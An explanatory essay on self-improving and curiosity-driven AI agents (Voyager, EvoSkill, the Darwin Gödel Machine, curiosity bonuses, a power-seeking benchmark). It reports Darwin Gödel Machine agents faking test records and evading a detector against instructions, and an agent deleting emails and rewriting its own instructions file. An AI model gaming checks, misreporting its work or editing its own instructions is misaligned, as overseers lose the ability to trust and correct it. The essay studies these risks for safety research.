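An agent that sets its own goals becomes more capable only if it keeps something it learned after each goal ends. LMA3, the agent in the text-only kitchen, kept a dictionary of action sequences. Voyager, a program that plays the video game Minecraft, keeps a *skill library* of short programs that can call one another, so an old skill can become part of a new one. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Voyager* as an agent that explores the game without human help. Minecraft sets no goal for players, who dig up blocks and turn them into tools. Better tools let them dig harder materials, from wood through stone and iron to diamond.

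### From proposal to reuse

Voyager relied on the language model GPT-4, with the cheaper GPT-3.5 for minor jobs. One pass through its loop works as follows:

1. GPT-4 proposes a task. Its prompt gives the ultimate goal as "to discover as many diverse things as possible", and describes the character's belongings, its surroundings, and the tasks that have succeeded or failed so far.
2. GPT-3.5 writes a general suggestion for doing the task. The program turns this text, together with feedback from the game, into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then retrieves the five stored skills whose descriptions have the most similar embeddings.
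3. GPT-4 writes a JavaScript function for the task. It can use the five skills and some basic commands, such as mining a block or crafting an item.
4. The program runs the function in the game and collects any error messages and progress reports, such as a note that the character needs two more planks.
5. A second GPT-4 prompt checks the character's state to judge whether the task is done, and suggests a correction if it isn't. GPT-4 gets up to four attempts at the function.
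6. After a success, GPT-3.5 describes the function in a few sentences, and the program stores both. After four failures, the program records the task as too hard. Either way, it returns to step 1, and the loop has no end.

The worked examples in Voyager's prompts show how a skill could pass through these steps. Suppose the task is to craft a wooden pickaxe. After the first attempt, the character has a crafting table, six planks and four sticks, but no pickaxe. The checker reports a failure and advises using three planks and two sticks at the table. GPT-4 corrects the function, the pickaxe appears in the character's inventory, and the program stores the skill.

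A later task is to mine eight blocks of cobblestone, which takes a pickaxe. Voyager retrieves the pickaxe skill, and GPT-4 writes a function that calls it if the character has no pickaxe, then looks for stone and mines eight blocks. Voyager stores this function too, so any later skill that needs cobblestone can call it without handling the pickaxe separately. In a test with 309 samples, the right skill was among the five retrieved 96.5% of the time.

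These skills gather only what is missing. The code-writing prompt instructs GPT-4 to check for the required items and first collect any that are missing, and one stored skill makes a furnace only when the character has none. Each skill therefore has a stopping point, and the agent keeps acquiring items only because step 1 keeps supplying new tasks.

### The results from 2023

Using the March 2023 version of GPT-4, Voyager found an average of 63 different items in 160 prompting iterations. It found 3.3 times as many items as AutoGPT, the best of the three other language-model agents tested, and traveled 2.3 times as far. The table shows how many iterations each system needed to make its first tool of each material, averaged over the successful runs among its three attempts.

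| First tool | AutoGPT | Voyager without its library | Voyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden | 92 | 7 | 6 |
| Stone | 94 | 9 | 11 |
| Iron | 135 | 29 | 21 |
| Diamond | Never | Never | 102, in one run |

The library made little difference at first but helped more later, when tasks built on earlier ones. Wang and colleagues also tested it in a new world, where the character started with an empty inventory and had four unfamiliar tasks, such as making a compass. Voyager completed all four in all three runs, averaging 18 to 21 passes per task. Without the library, it averaged 26 to 36 passes and failed one of twelve attempts. AutoGPT failed all twelve attempts on its own but succeeded in four with Voyager's library, so another agent could gain part of Voyager's ability by reading its files.

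How Voyager chose and checked its tasks mattered even more. When Wang and colleagues replaced the task proposer with a random choice from a list of 101 items, Voyager found 93% fewer items, because many tasks came up before it could do them. Without the checker, it found 73% fewer. It found 5.7 times as many items with GPT-4 writing the code as with GPT-3.5.

These results come from three runs with a model that newer ones have long since surpassed, but a newer model doesn't automatically do better in the same loop. Smyth and Suglia (2025, *VoyagerVision*) replaced GPT-4 with GPT-4o and made only the changes needed to get it working. The agent then took 19 passes instead of 11 to make a stone pickaxe, and made an iron one in only two of three runs. They suspect the original prompts suited GPT-4 better.

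### An explorer without a reward

Voyager explores without a player's orders, but its exploration does not train GPT-4 to be curious. Wang and colleagues encourage readers to see the agent as curious by writing that curiosity drives its choice of tasks and by comparing the method to novelty search. But Voyager receives no reward of any kind, and nothing in its loop changes GPT-4's weights. Wang and colleagues could only send text to the model and read its replies. Everything Voyager learns is in its library and its lists of completed and failed tasks, so if those files were deleted, it would have to start again with basic tasks such as chopping wood.

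The drive to discover therefore comes from the request in the prompt, which the loop repeats indefinitely. The experiments can't show what GPT-4 would do in Minecraft without that request, because every version received either the request or a task that Voyager's designers had chosen.

Voyager's results show that the amount an agent gathers is a poor measure of how strongly it is driven to gather. Wang and colleagues told AutoGPT, ReAct and Reflexion to "get as many items as possible", a more direct instruction to acquire than Voyager's. AutoGPT found about 19 items on average, and the other two never found more than five. Voyager gathered more because it proposed feasible tasks in a sensible order and kept the code that worked.

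There is no reward to run out or for hoarding to increase. Staying alive also had little value, because the program revived the character nearby with all its belongings when it died. But the skill library lasts beyond a single run, as the new-world test showed, and the prompt gives the agent a standing reason to keep adding to it.

### What the prompt requests and what the game requires

Much of Voyager's gathering comes directly from its instructions. In step 1, GPT-4 is instructed that the player should "look for rare resources" and "upgrade my equipment and tools", and should open any chest whose contents are unknown. The suggested tasks are to mine, craft, smelt, kill, cook or equip something. The prompt excludes building, planting and trading because the checker works from text and can't see the screen, and it excludes shelters so that the character keeps moving. An agent choosing among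 these tasks will spend nearly all its time acquiring things, whatever its tendencies.

Smyth and Suglia gave Voyager screenshots so that it could check its structures visually, and replaced the goal of discovery with building as many diverse things as possible. They also removed the rule about rare resources and the rules against construction. In 12 runs of 50 passes, the new system completed an average of 2.75 different structures, mostly simple ones like poles and walls. It still gathered resources such as wood, but Smyth and Suglia report that it did so mainly to supply its building.

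Some of that remaining gathering comes from Minecraft itself, where an agent has to obtain every block it puts in a wall. An agent seeking new kinds of item needs tools even more, since it can't mine a diamond without an iron pickaxe. Some gathering still came from the prompt, which told the agent to carry at least 16 blocks of dirt as scaffolding before each build. Smyth and Suglia also switched the model and added the pictures when they changed the goal, and they didn't score gathering in this experiment, so the results can't show how much each cause contributed.

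Minecraft's creative mode, which gives players an unlimited supply of every block, would allow a cleaner test. An agent that kept mining iron there would be following a habit or an instruction, because it wouldn't need the iron. Running the original discovery prompt and the building prompt in both modes would separate the effect of the request from the effect of scarcity. A language model might also gather materials because the guides and forum posts it learned from describe Minecraft as a progression from wood to diamond, and creative mode could reveal that habit too.

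Voyager's original design shows little sign of hoarding. Wang and colleagues counted kinds of item, so a second iron ingot added nothing to the score they reported. The prompt permits repeating a task only when harder tasks need more material. In one of the checker's worked examples, the task is to move surplus items into a chest until at most 20 of the character's 36 inventory slots are full.

### Libraries that keep what scores well

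Skill libraries have since spread from Minecraft to office and coding work. In *EvoSkill*, Alzubi, Provenzano and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to Voyager and describe its current form, an open format called Agent Skills that the coding assistant Claude Code and other tools have adopted. Each skill is a folder containing a file of instructions and sometimes scripts. The agent first loads only a short description of each skill and reads the full instructions when it needs them, so it can keep many skills without using much of its context.

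People still write most skills by hand. EvoSkill automates this with three agents. The first attempts a batch of questions. The second compares the first agent's failures with the correct answers, reads a log of earlier proposals and their results, and proposes a new skill or a change to an old one. The third writes the skill folder. EvoSkill then tests the first agent with the new skill on a separate set of questions. It keeps a short list of the best versions of the agent, and adds the new one if there is room or if it beats the weakest. The model's weights don't change.

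This test differs from Voyager's, which keeps any program that has worked once. Alzubi and colleagues' algorithm is a little looser than their description of it, which says that it keeps only skills that improve the score. If the three versions on the list score 60%, 62% and 65%, and a new skill lowers the best one from 65% to 61%, the resulting version still replaces the one at 60%. That may be useful, since a poor intermediate version can lead to a good one, but the list can then contain skills that have only done harm so far.

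With Claude Opus 4.5 as the model, EvoSkill raised accuracy on questions about US Treasury records from 60.6% to 65.8% in its best single run, and to about 68% when Alzubi and colleagues merged the skills from separate runs. They ran each Treasury configuration only once and selected versions using 17 questions, so a single answer changed a version's score by almost six points. On SealQA, a set of questions for which web searches return conflicting or unhelpful results, accuracy rose from 26.6% to 38.7%.

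One skill from SealQA, which bears directly on acquisition, makes the agent search exhaustively, try other readings of the question and check several sources before it answers. Alzubi and colleagues copied this skill unchanged to another web-search benchmark, where accuracy rose from 43.5% to 48.8%, or about seven more correct answers out of 128. A habit of gathering information that began as a means to one task thus moved to another as a text file, without any network having to learn it. If someone installed the skill in an agent whose tasks needed one quick search, the agent might keep searching for no benefit. But anyone can find the habit by reading the file and then delete it, neither of which is possible with a habit in a network's weights.

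### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Voyager and EvoSkill both add to an agent's skills but do not change the process that adds them. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) points to this limit in Voyager and similar agents, and contrasts them with systems that recursively rewrite themselves. Self-rewriting goes back to Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine*, a theoretical program that changes its own code once it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for nearly all changes, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a test in *Darwin Gödel Machine*.

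Their system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a frozen language model and a program that gives it two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Pick a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far. The chance of being picked rises with an agent's benchmark score and falls with the number of children it already has.
2. Have the parent read the logs of its own benchmark attempts and propose one new feature for itself.
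3. Have the parent write that feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. Test the child on coding tasks, and add it to the archive if its code compiles and it can still edit code.

The number of children plays a similar role to visit counts in Go-Explore. Suppose, to simplify, that an agent's weight were its score divided by one plus its number of children. An agent that scores 50% and has four children would have a weight of 0.10, and an agent that scores 20% and has none would have a weight of 0.20, so the system would be twice as likely to build on the weaker agent. Every agent keeps some chance of being picked, because a change that looks useless now may later lead to a good one.

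Over 80 iterations, the system's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better editing tools, ways of managing long texts, and a step for reviewing their own work. The system did worse when the original agent made all the changes, so that improved agents never made later ones, and when it kept no archive and always built on its latest version. Zhang and colleagues also found that the improvements carried over to other models and benchmarks.

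Unlike Voyager, this system selects for growing capability. A child must outperform its relatives to have many descendants, and it must remain able to modify code to have any. Neither the score nor the count of children takes computing time into account, so a feature that used ten times as much computing to solve a few more problems would be an advantage. Selection can fill the surviving programs with whatever behaviors raised the score, which each child inherits as code, but it doesn't put a wish for computing power into any network, because the language model never changes.

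Selection of this kind also favours cheating when cheating raises the score. Sakana AI, one of the organisations behind the project, reported that some agents had faked records of tests they never ran. When the researchers set the system to fix this, one version scored well by removing the markers their detector relied on, against explicit instructions. This doesn't require an agent to want to deceive anyone, because the search tries many changes and keeps those that score well. If the researchers hadn't noticed, the system could have favoured the cheating version as a starting point for later ones.

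Zhang and colleagues limited the damage by running the agents in isolated environments, where each change could be traced back through an agent's ancestors, and by keeping the archive and the rule for picking parents out of the agents' reach. As future work, they describe letting agents edit the archive and the rule, and also rewrite the scripts that train the language model. Rewriting the training scripts would matter more here, because it would carry whatever the search favours into a network's weights, where nobody can read it as code.

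### Successors that improve how they improve

Later systems have moved in that direction. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) surveys several, including the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent partly by its *clade* (the agent and all its descendants). Suppose agent A scores 50% but none of its descendants passes 52%, while agent B scores 40% and has descendants at 60%. The Darwin Gödel Machine would favour A if the two had equally many children, but a rule based on clades can favour B.

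A clade rule is designed to favor agents that help their successors, an effect that selection by later results had by accident in the prisoner's dilemma experiments described earlier. An agent whose code left useful tools, notes or access for its descendants would do well under such a rule, even if these did nothing for the agent's own score.

The survey also describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while it works on a software problem, with no separate stage for evolution. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine by joining the agent that does the task and the agent that writes the next version into one editable program, so a change can also alter how the system makes later changes. The system still tests its task agents by experiment, and that test is the main fixed point from which people can steer it. Much therefore depends on keeping the test out of the system's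 reach, as the faked test records show.

### The case for safety first

The worry that open-ended systems trade control for creativity came up earlier with novelty search. In *Position*, the 2026 version of the paper that made this argument, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues apply it to agents built on language models, including Voyager and the Darwin Gödel Machine. They argue that researchers must deal with the risks before people deploy such agents widely, because a single safety test provides little evidence about a system that keeps changing.

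To make this precise, they let $R_t(A)$ be the harm that an observer with the knowledge available at time $t$ expects from an artifact $A$. Certification fails if

$$\exists\, t<t'<t^*:\quad R_t(A_{t'})\le\epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad R_t(A_{t^*})>\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest acceptable risk. So an early artifact passes and a later one doesn't. The formula misses the more dangerous case, however, because it measures both risks with the knowledge available at time $t$. An observer in this position can already see that the later artifact is too risky. The harder problem is an artifact that looks safe at time $t$ and proves harmful once the observer knows more.

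Reviewing each skill in a library separately isn't enough when skills can call one another. A skill that lists a user's recent files and a skill that sends a file to another computer might each pass review. A later skill that calls both could send out private documents, and the people who approved the first two would not have seen the later one.

Sheth and colleagues also suggest that open-ended systems may develop intrinsic drives, citing human evolution as Turner does. The comparison doesn't fit Voyager or the Darwin Gödel Machine closely, because evolution changed the brains that produce human drives, whereas these systems change only files and code around a fixed model. It would fit better if developers trained the next model on the records of such a system. Their claim that open-ended systems have no fixed objective is untrue here, as it was of novelty search, since Voyager's prompt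 and the Darwin Gödel Machine's benchmark stay the same throughout.

As early signs of trouble, Sheth and colleagues cite reports about OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers and accounts. In one, the agent lost an instruction to ask before acting when it condensed its working memory, and began deleting a user's emails. In another, it scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the file describing its own character, and nobody noticed for two weeks. The second report would matter for where a drive sits, because a prompt is harder to correct if the agent can write to it. But the evidence is thin. The source for the emails is a newspaper article and the source for the nightly job is a web post about agent permissions, and neither is a technical investigation. Even if accurate, the first report describes a lost instruction, not a drive to acquire anything.

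They also describe an unavoidable trade-off between speed, novelty and safety, in which improving any two makes the third worse. They give examples but no proof. Voyager is a partial counterexample. Its checker sometimes makes GPT-4 try again, but removing the checker cut Voyager's discoveries by 73%. The checker tests for success rather than harm, but this result shows that supervision doesn't always slow exploration.

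Some of the remedies Sheth and colleagues propose would suit skill libraries. Designers could limit how much a system may change from one artifact to the next, have monitors that use little compute pass doubtful cases to more capable ones, and run adversarial tests on the whole evolving process instead of a single version. Sceptics reply that such limits may not hold, or may remove the benefits of open-endedness. Sheth and colleagues answer that they don't want to restrict development broadly, only to find the risks early. A simple limit for a skill library could be to hold each new skill until a person or a separate program has read it together with every skill it calls.

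## Curiosity in language models: training bonuses and measured behaviour

Voyager's library and the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive grow without changing the underlying language model. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights, so adding a novelty bonus to it could train a preference into the model itself. Several groups have tried such bonuses, mostly to improve reasoning.

### An episode made of words

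In the usual set-up, called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, the model writes a solution to a problem and a program compares its final answer with the known one. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and describes it in standard terms. The state is the problem plus the text so far, the action is the next *token* (a word or part of a word), and the episode is one complete answer. Each token is added to the text, so the only randomness is in the model's choice of tokens. Unless the model has tools, it has nothing outside its answer to explore, and only its own writing can be new.

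The model still needs to explore, because it earns a reward only at the end and one early mistake can spoil a long solution. Training tends to make it settle quickly on a few approaches, and its next-token probabilities concentrate on one or two choices. Researchers call this *entropy collapse*, and it can keep the model from finding better approaches.

### A bonus for surprising answers

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE* (Curiosity-Driven Exploration), first tried counting visits, as in the maze of forty squares. Their program turned each solution into an embedding, assigned it to one of many cells, and counted how often each cell came up. Most solutions fell into the same or neighbouring cells, so the counts couldn't distinguish one line of reasoning from another.

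They then used the model's own probabilities. If the model answers question $q$ with tokens $o_1, \ldots, o_T$, the bonus is

$$B = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(o_t \mid o_{<t}, q)$$

where $\pi(o_t \mid o_{<t}, q)$ is the probability the model gave each token just before writing it. This is the average surprise per token, the logarithm of a quantity called *perplexity*. If the model gave every token a probability of 90%, the bonus is 0.11, and at 50% it is 0.69.

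A model could earn this bonus by writing nonsense, so Dai and colleagues limit it:

$$\tilde r = r + \omega_t \min\!\Big(\frac{|r|}{\kappa},\ \alpha B\Big)$$

Here $r$ is the task reward, $\alpha$ scales the bonus, $\kappa$ caps it at a fraction of the task reward, and $\omega_t$ is its weight at training step $t$. With a suitable cap, the bonus can't turn the penalty for a wrong answer into a reward.

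The training algorithm, GRPO, has the model write several solutions to the same problem. It subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the *advantage*, makes a solution more likely in future if it is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, with $\alpha = \omega_t = 1$ and $\kappa = 2$. The table shows a group of four solutions.

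| Solution | Bonus | Total reward | Advantage without bonus | Advantage with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, surprising | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.00 | 1.14 |
| Correct, familiar | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Wrong, surprising | 0.4 | −0.6 | −1.00 | −0.84 |
| Wrong, familiar | 0.1 | −0.9 | −1.00 | −1.14 |

The bonus strengthens the surprising correct solution most and weakens the confident mistake most. Dai and colleagues prove a general version of this result. The more common entropy bonus can't do the same because it depends on the spread of probabilities at each step, not on which token the model chose.

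The cap limits the bonus less than it appears to, because on a problem the model always gets right, the bonus is the whole training signal. Suppose all four solutions are correct, two of them surprising and two familiar. Without the bonus, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. With it, the rewards are 1.4, 1.4, 1.1 and 1.1. Subtracting their mean and dividing by their small standard deviation gives advantages of +1 for the surprising solutions and −1 for the familiar ones. The bonus then discourages familiar solutions as strongly as the task reward normally discourages wrong ones.

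### What the bonus achieved

Dai and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, and tested it on four sets of mathematics problems. The schedule for the bonus weight made a large difference:

| Weight of the bonus during training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No bonus | 48.2% |
| Constant | 48.2% |
| Falling in a straight line | 48.7% |
| Falling along a cosine curve | 49.7% |
| High at first, then removed abruptly | 50.6% |

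Before reinforcement learning, the model averaged 9.2%, so the task reward accounts for 39 points of the improvement and the best bonus for 2.4. A constant bonus added nothing to the average, and the model's choices kept fluctuating. That fits the arithmetic above, in which the bonus keeps disrupting solutions the model has already mastered.

The bonus also kept the model more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones throughout training. Under ordinary training, this difference was present at first but disappeared.

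A second version uses a critic, a network that forecasts reward, with several outputs trained on different samples of the data. The bonus is how much these outputs disagree. With 16 outputs, average accuracy rose from 46.5% to 48.6%. The disagreement fell steadily during training as similar solutions came up again, much as a visit-count bonus fades.

The perplexity bonus fades less reliably. It shrinks as a solution becomes more probable, but the method keeps no record of past solutions, so a solution the model has abandoned becomes surprising and earns the bonus again. The schedule ends the bonus. Nothing carries over from one answer to the next, and a model solving mathematics problems without tools has nothing to acquire.

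### Six bonuses under one name

Yang and colleagues' survey sorts six methods of this kind by whether they score single tokens or whole solutions, and matches each with an older technique.

| Method | What raises the reward | Older relative |
|---|---|---|
| CDE | Improbable text, or disagreement within the critic | Random network distillation |
| CD-RLHF | Prediction errors on tokens outside the model's top choices | Prediction-error curiosity |
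| i-MENTOR | Prediction errors over whole solutions, for wrong answers only | Random network distillation |
| MERCI | Solutions of a kind that has rarely come up | Visit counts |
| DACE | Certainty on easy problems, uncertainty on hard ones | Uncertainty |
| INTUITOR | Certainty, with no task reward at all | Uncertainty |

The first four methods reward novelty in some form, but INTUITOR rewards a model for confidence, which is nearly the opposite of what CDE does. The label "intrinsic motivation" therefore doesn't indicate what a method encourages. CDE also only loosely resembles random network distillation, whose predictor trains on screens that the game produces. CDE's perplexity bonus measures only how probable the model rates its own text.

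Yang and colleagues warn that incoherent output can inflate token-level novelty scores, and note that researchers have not yet compared these methods on a shared benchmark. They suggest that confidence may be a more natural signal than novelty for a model already trained on so much text.

These bonuses would put only indirect pressure on an agent to acquire things, even if it had tools. An unusual command would earn the perplexity bonus whether it opened a new account or misspelled a filename. But if an unusual command got around a permission and the task then succeeded, the attempt would fall in the first row of the group of four, and training would strengthen that route more than the ordinary one. The task reward would still be the main pressure, as it is for any agent that acquires access as a means to an end.

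### Sampling and curiosity

Schmidhuber, whose work began this field, is among the researchers who now object to calling such methods curious. In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue that current language-model agents explore "stochastically". A deployed model is a fixed function that takes in text and returns probabilities for the next token. Making its choices more random, generating many answers and keeping the best, or giving it retrieved documents changes the function's input or how a program picks from its output, but the function itself stays the same after the agent has seen how the world responds.

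They reserve the word "curious" for a system that meets four conditions, and add a fifth for open-ended curiosity:

1. The system predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
2. Its predictions improve during the episode because of what it observes.
3. It chooses actions according to where it expects its predictions to improve.
4. It keeps the improvement after the observations have left its context window, the text the model can take in at once.
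5. It chooses for itself what to investigate.

Their example is an agent studying a new material. A stochastic explorer generates many hypotheses, tests them in any order and adds the failures to its context. A curious one works out what each hypothesis predicts for each possible experiment, then runs the experiment that would best distinguish between the hypotheses. If two hypotheses both predict that the material will melt at 900 degrees, heating it to that point won't show which is right, however often the agent repeats the test.

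CDE fails the first condition because its signal concerns the model's own text. Voyager stores what it learns, but it doesn't score predictions about Minecraft, so it can't choose actions to improve those predictions. Systems such as The AI Scientist, which runs its own research projects, set many of their own subgoals, but people still define the problem.

Three systems come closer. WorldLLM keeps a list of plain-language hypotheses about how its environment works, revises them as it acts, and chooses actions based on how badly they predict the results. SENSEI trains a model of its world and seeks out situations where that model is uncertain. AutoDiscovery measures how strongly a language model believes a hypothesis before and after an experiment on real data, and uses the change to direct its search. None fully meets the fifth condition. For example, WorldLLM relies on a human description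 of the environment, and AutoDiscovery chooses its own questions but only about datasets that people supply.

An agent that fails these conditions can still acquire a great deal, as Voyager does, so failing them does not show that an agent is safe. Meeting them would give an agent stronger reasons to acquire. The third condition, like a learning-progress reward, can give it a reason to fetch a key. The fourth lets it benefit in later episodes from what it found behind the door, and the fifth removes the limit of a human-defined topic. Amayuelas and colleagues want researchers to build such agents. They mention keeping the agents' curiosity aligned with human interests, but the tests they propose check only whether an agent is curious.

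### Can learning in context count?

The most serious objection to their argument is that a language model does learn during an episode. If a coding agent runs a few commands and finds that a project keeps its tests in an odd place, it predicts the results of later commands better, although its weights haven't changed. Some theorists describe this *in-context learning* as a form of Bayesian updating, in which each new piece of text shifts the model towards the explanation that best fits the text.

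Amayuelas and colleagues largely accept this for the first two conditions. They reply that the agent fails the third because it still chooses its commands to finish the task and not to improve its predictions, and that it fails the fourth because the improvement disappears with the context. Both replies are more about how people currently build agents than about any limit on in-context learning. Agents can write notes, for instance, and in the island experiment by Cloos and colleagues such notes carried useful discoveries through the resets. Amayuelas and colleagues propose a similar test for the fourth condition, in which an agent's predictions stay accurate after a reset that keeps its memory but not after one that wipes it. The island experiment, however, measured how well the agents built towers and not what they predicted.

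For the third condition, they cite the policy that Elmoznino and colleagues trained on learning progress, and add that the method works only when actions don't change the environment. The proof shows only that the reward is biased in other environments, and a biased reward may still train a useful explorer.

The restriction matters for acquisition. If the outcome of an action doesn't depend on the current state, trying a door has the same result whether or not the agent holds the key. The theory therefore best supports in-context curiosity in a setting where collecting things can't help.

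Another objection is that reinforcement learning does update the weights. Amayuelas and colleagues answer that these updates come between episodes, too late for the agent to use when it chooses an action. That is a fair point about whether an agent is curious by their definition, but training could produce a lasting disposition through those same updates.

Their test for the third condition has a related problem. A curious agent should prefer the more informative of several actions that serve the task about equally well, and should lose that preference when researchers remove the intrinsic signal. This works for a program that calculates a curiosity score as it acts. But if training had built the preference into the network, it would remain after the signal was removed. That agent would fail the test, although it is the case of most concern for safety.

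### Asking 13 models about exploration and power

Researchers can test models for curious behaviour without settling what counts as curiosity. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* scores 13 models from 0 to 1 on five kinds of misaligned motive, including curiosity and power-seeking. The models include GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and five versions of Alibaba's Qwen. Each motive has two tests, one more direct and one meant to detect the tendency in a realistic decision.

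| Motive | Test | Items | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | Ambiguous requests | 200 | Asking for clarification |
| Curiosity | Multiple-choice dilemmas | 150 | Exploring unknown content at a cost to safety |
| Power-seeking | Multiple-choice scenarios with no obvious task | 1,000 | Choosing the option that gains power |
| Power-seeking | Planning a task under increasing pressure | 400 | Plans that gather resources or strengthen the model, more so if they come early |

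The score for each motive is the average of its two tests. A model that asks for clarification 60% of the time and never takes the risky option therefore gets the same curiosity score, 0.3, as a model that never asks and takes the risky option 60% of the time, even though only the second goes beyond its authorised scope.

The power-seeking tests are better designed to separate seeking power as a means from seeking it as an end. The scenarios with no task test whether a model chooses power when it would serve no assigned goal, and the planning test measures whether it gathers power as a means. Averaging the two hides this distinction, because a model that sought resources only to finish its work could get the same score as one that sought power for its own sake.

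Curiosity scores were generally lower than those for the other motives. Power-seeking scores were intermediate and varied considerably between models. Sycophancy and a bias towards AI systems were the most pronounced, with many models scoring about 0.5 or more. The researchers chart each model's scores but don't report a correlation between curiosity and power-seeking, so the study doesn't establish whether the two rise together. Both were low in one model, Qwen3.5-27B, where neither exceeded 0.3, the researchers' threshold for corrective training.

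A correlation between curiosity and power-seeking scores would be hard to interpret, because anything that raises several motives at once could make the two rise together without either causing the other. Extended reasoning may be one such factor, since switching it on in three Qwen models raised the average of the five motive scores by 18% to 33%. A general tendency to pick the bolder answer in multiple-choice questions could also raise both scores.

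All four tests are also question-and-answer tests, in which the models describe what they would choose or plan but have no tools for taking anything. Cloos and colleagues' early runs, in which some agents read the source code of their own world, are closer to real behaviour, though those agents had no authorised task to deviate from.

### From a bonus to a disposition

The 13 scores can't show that a curiosity objective causes models to seek power, because the study doesn't identify any of the models as trained on one. Testing this would require training the same model with and without an exploration bonus, switching the bonus off, and then measuring how often each version takes resources or goes beyond its scope.

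None of the studies described here does all of this. Dai and colleagues come closest, since they trained the same Qwen model with and without a bonus and kept the rest of the training the same. But they measured only its accuracy in mathematics, the spread of its choices and its confidence. Their abrupt schedule removes the bonus before training ends, so its final model would be a good one to test for habits that persist without the bonus.

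An easy first step would be to give both versions the 1,750 curiosity and power-seeking questions. The comparison would need a control for randomness, because a perplexity bonus makes a model's choices more varied. Suppose the ordinary version chose the risky option in a two-option question 10% of the time. If the version trained with the bonus behaved the same way but answered at random in a fifth of cases, it would choose that option 18% of the time without being any more curious. Comparing both with a third version, trained with an ordinary entropy bonus until its answers were as varied as those of the perplexity-trained version, would separate the effects of curiosity and randomness.

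A stronger test would use an agent with tools. Researchers could train it on coding tasks with a bonus for discovering something about its environment, as the first of the five conditions requires. They could then remove the bonus, give the agent tasks it can finish with the access it already has, and count how often it opens files, accounts or machines it doesn't need. If it did this more often than a version trained without the bonus, even when the files held nothing it could learn from, training would have produced a habit of acquiring access. If it stopped once the files held nothing new, it would have acquired access only to find things out.
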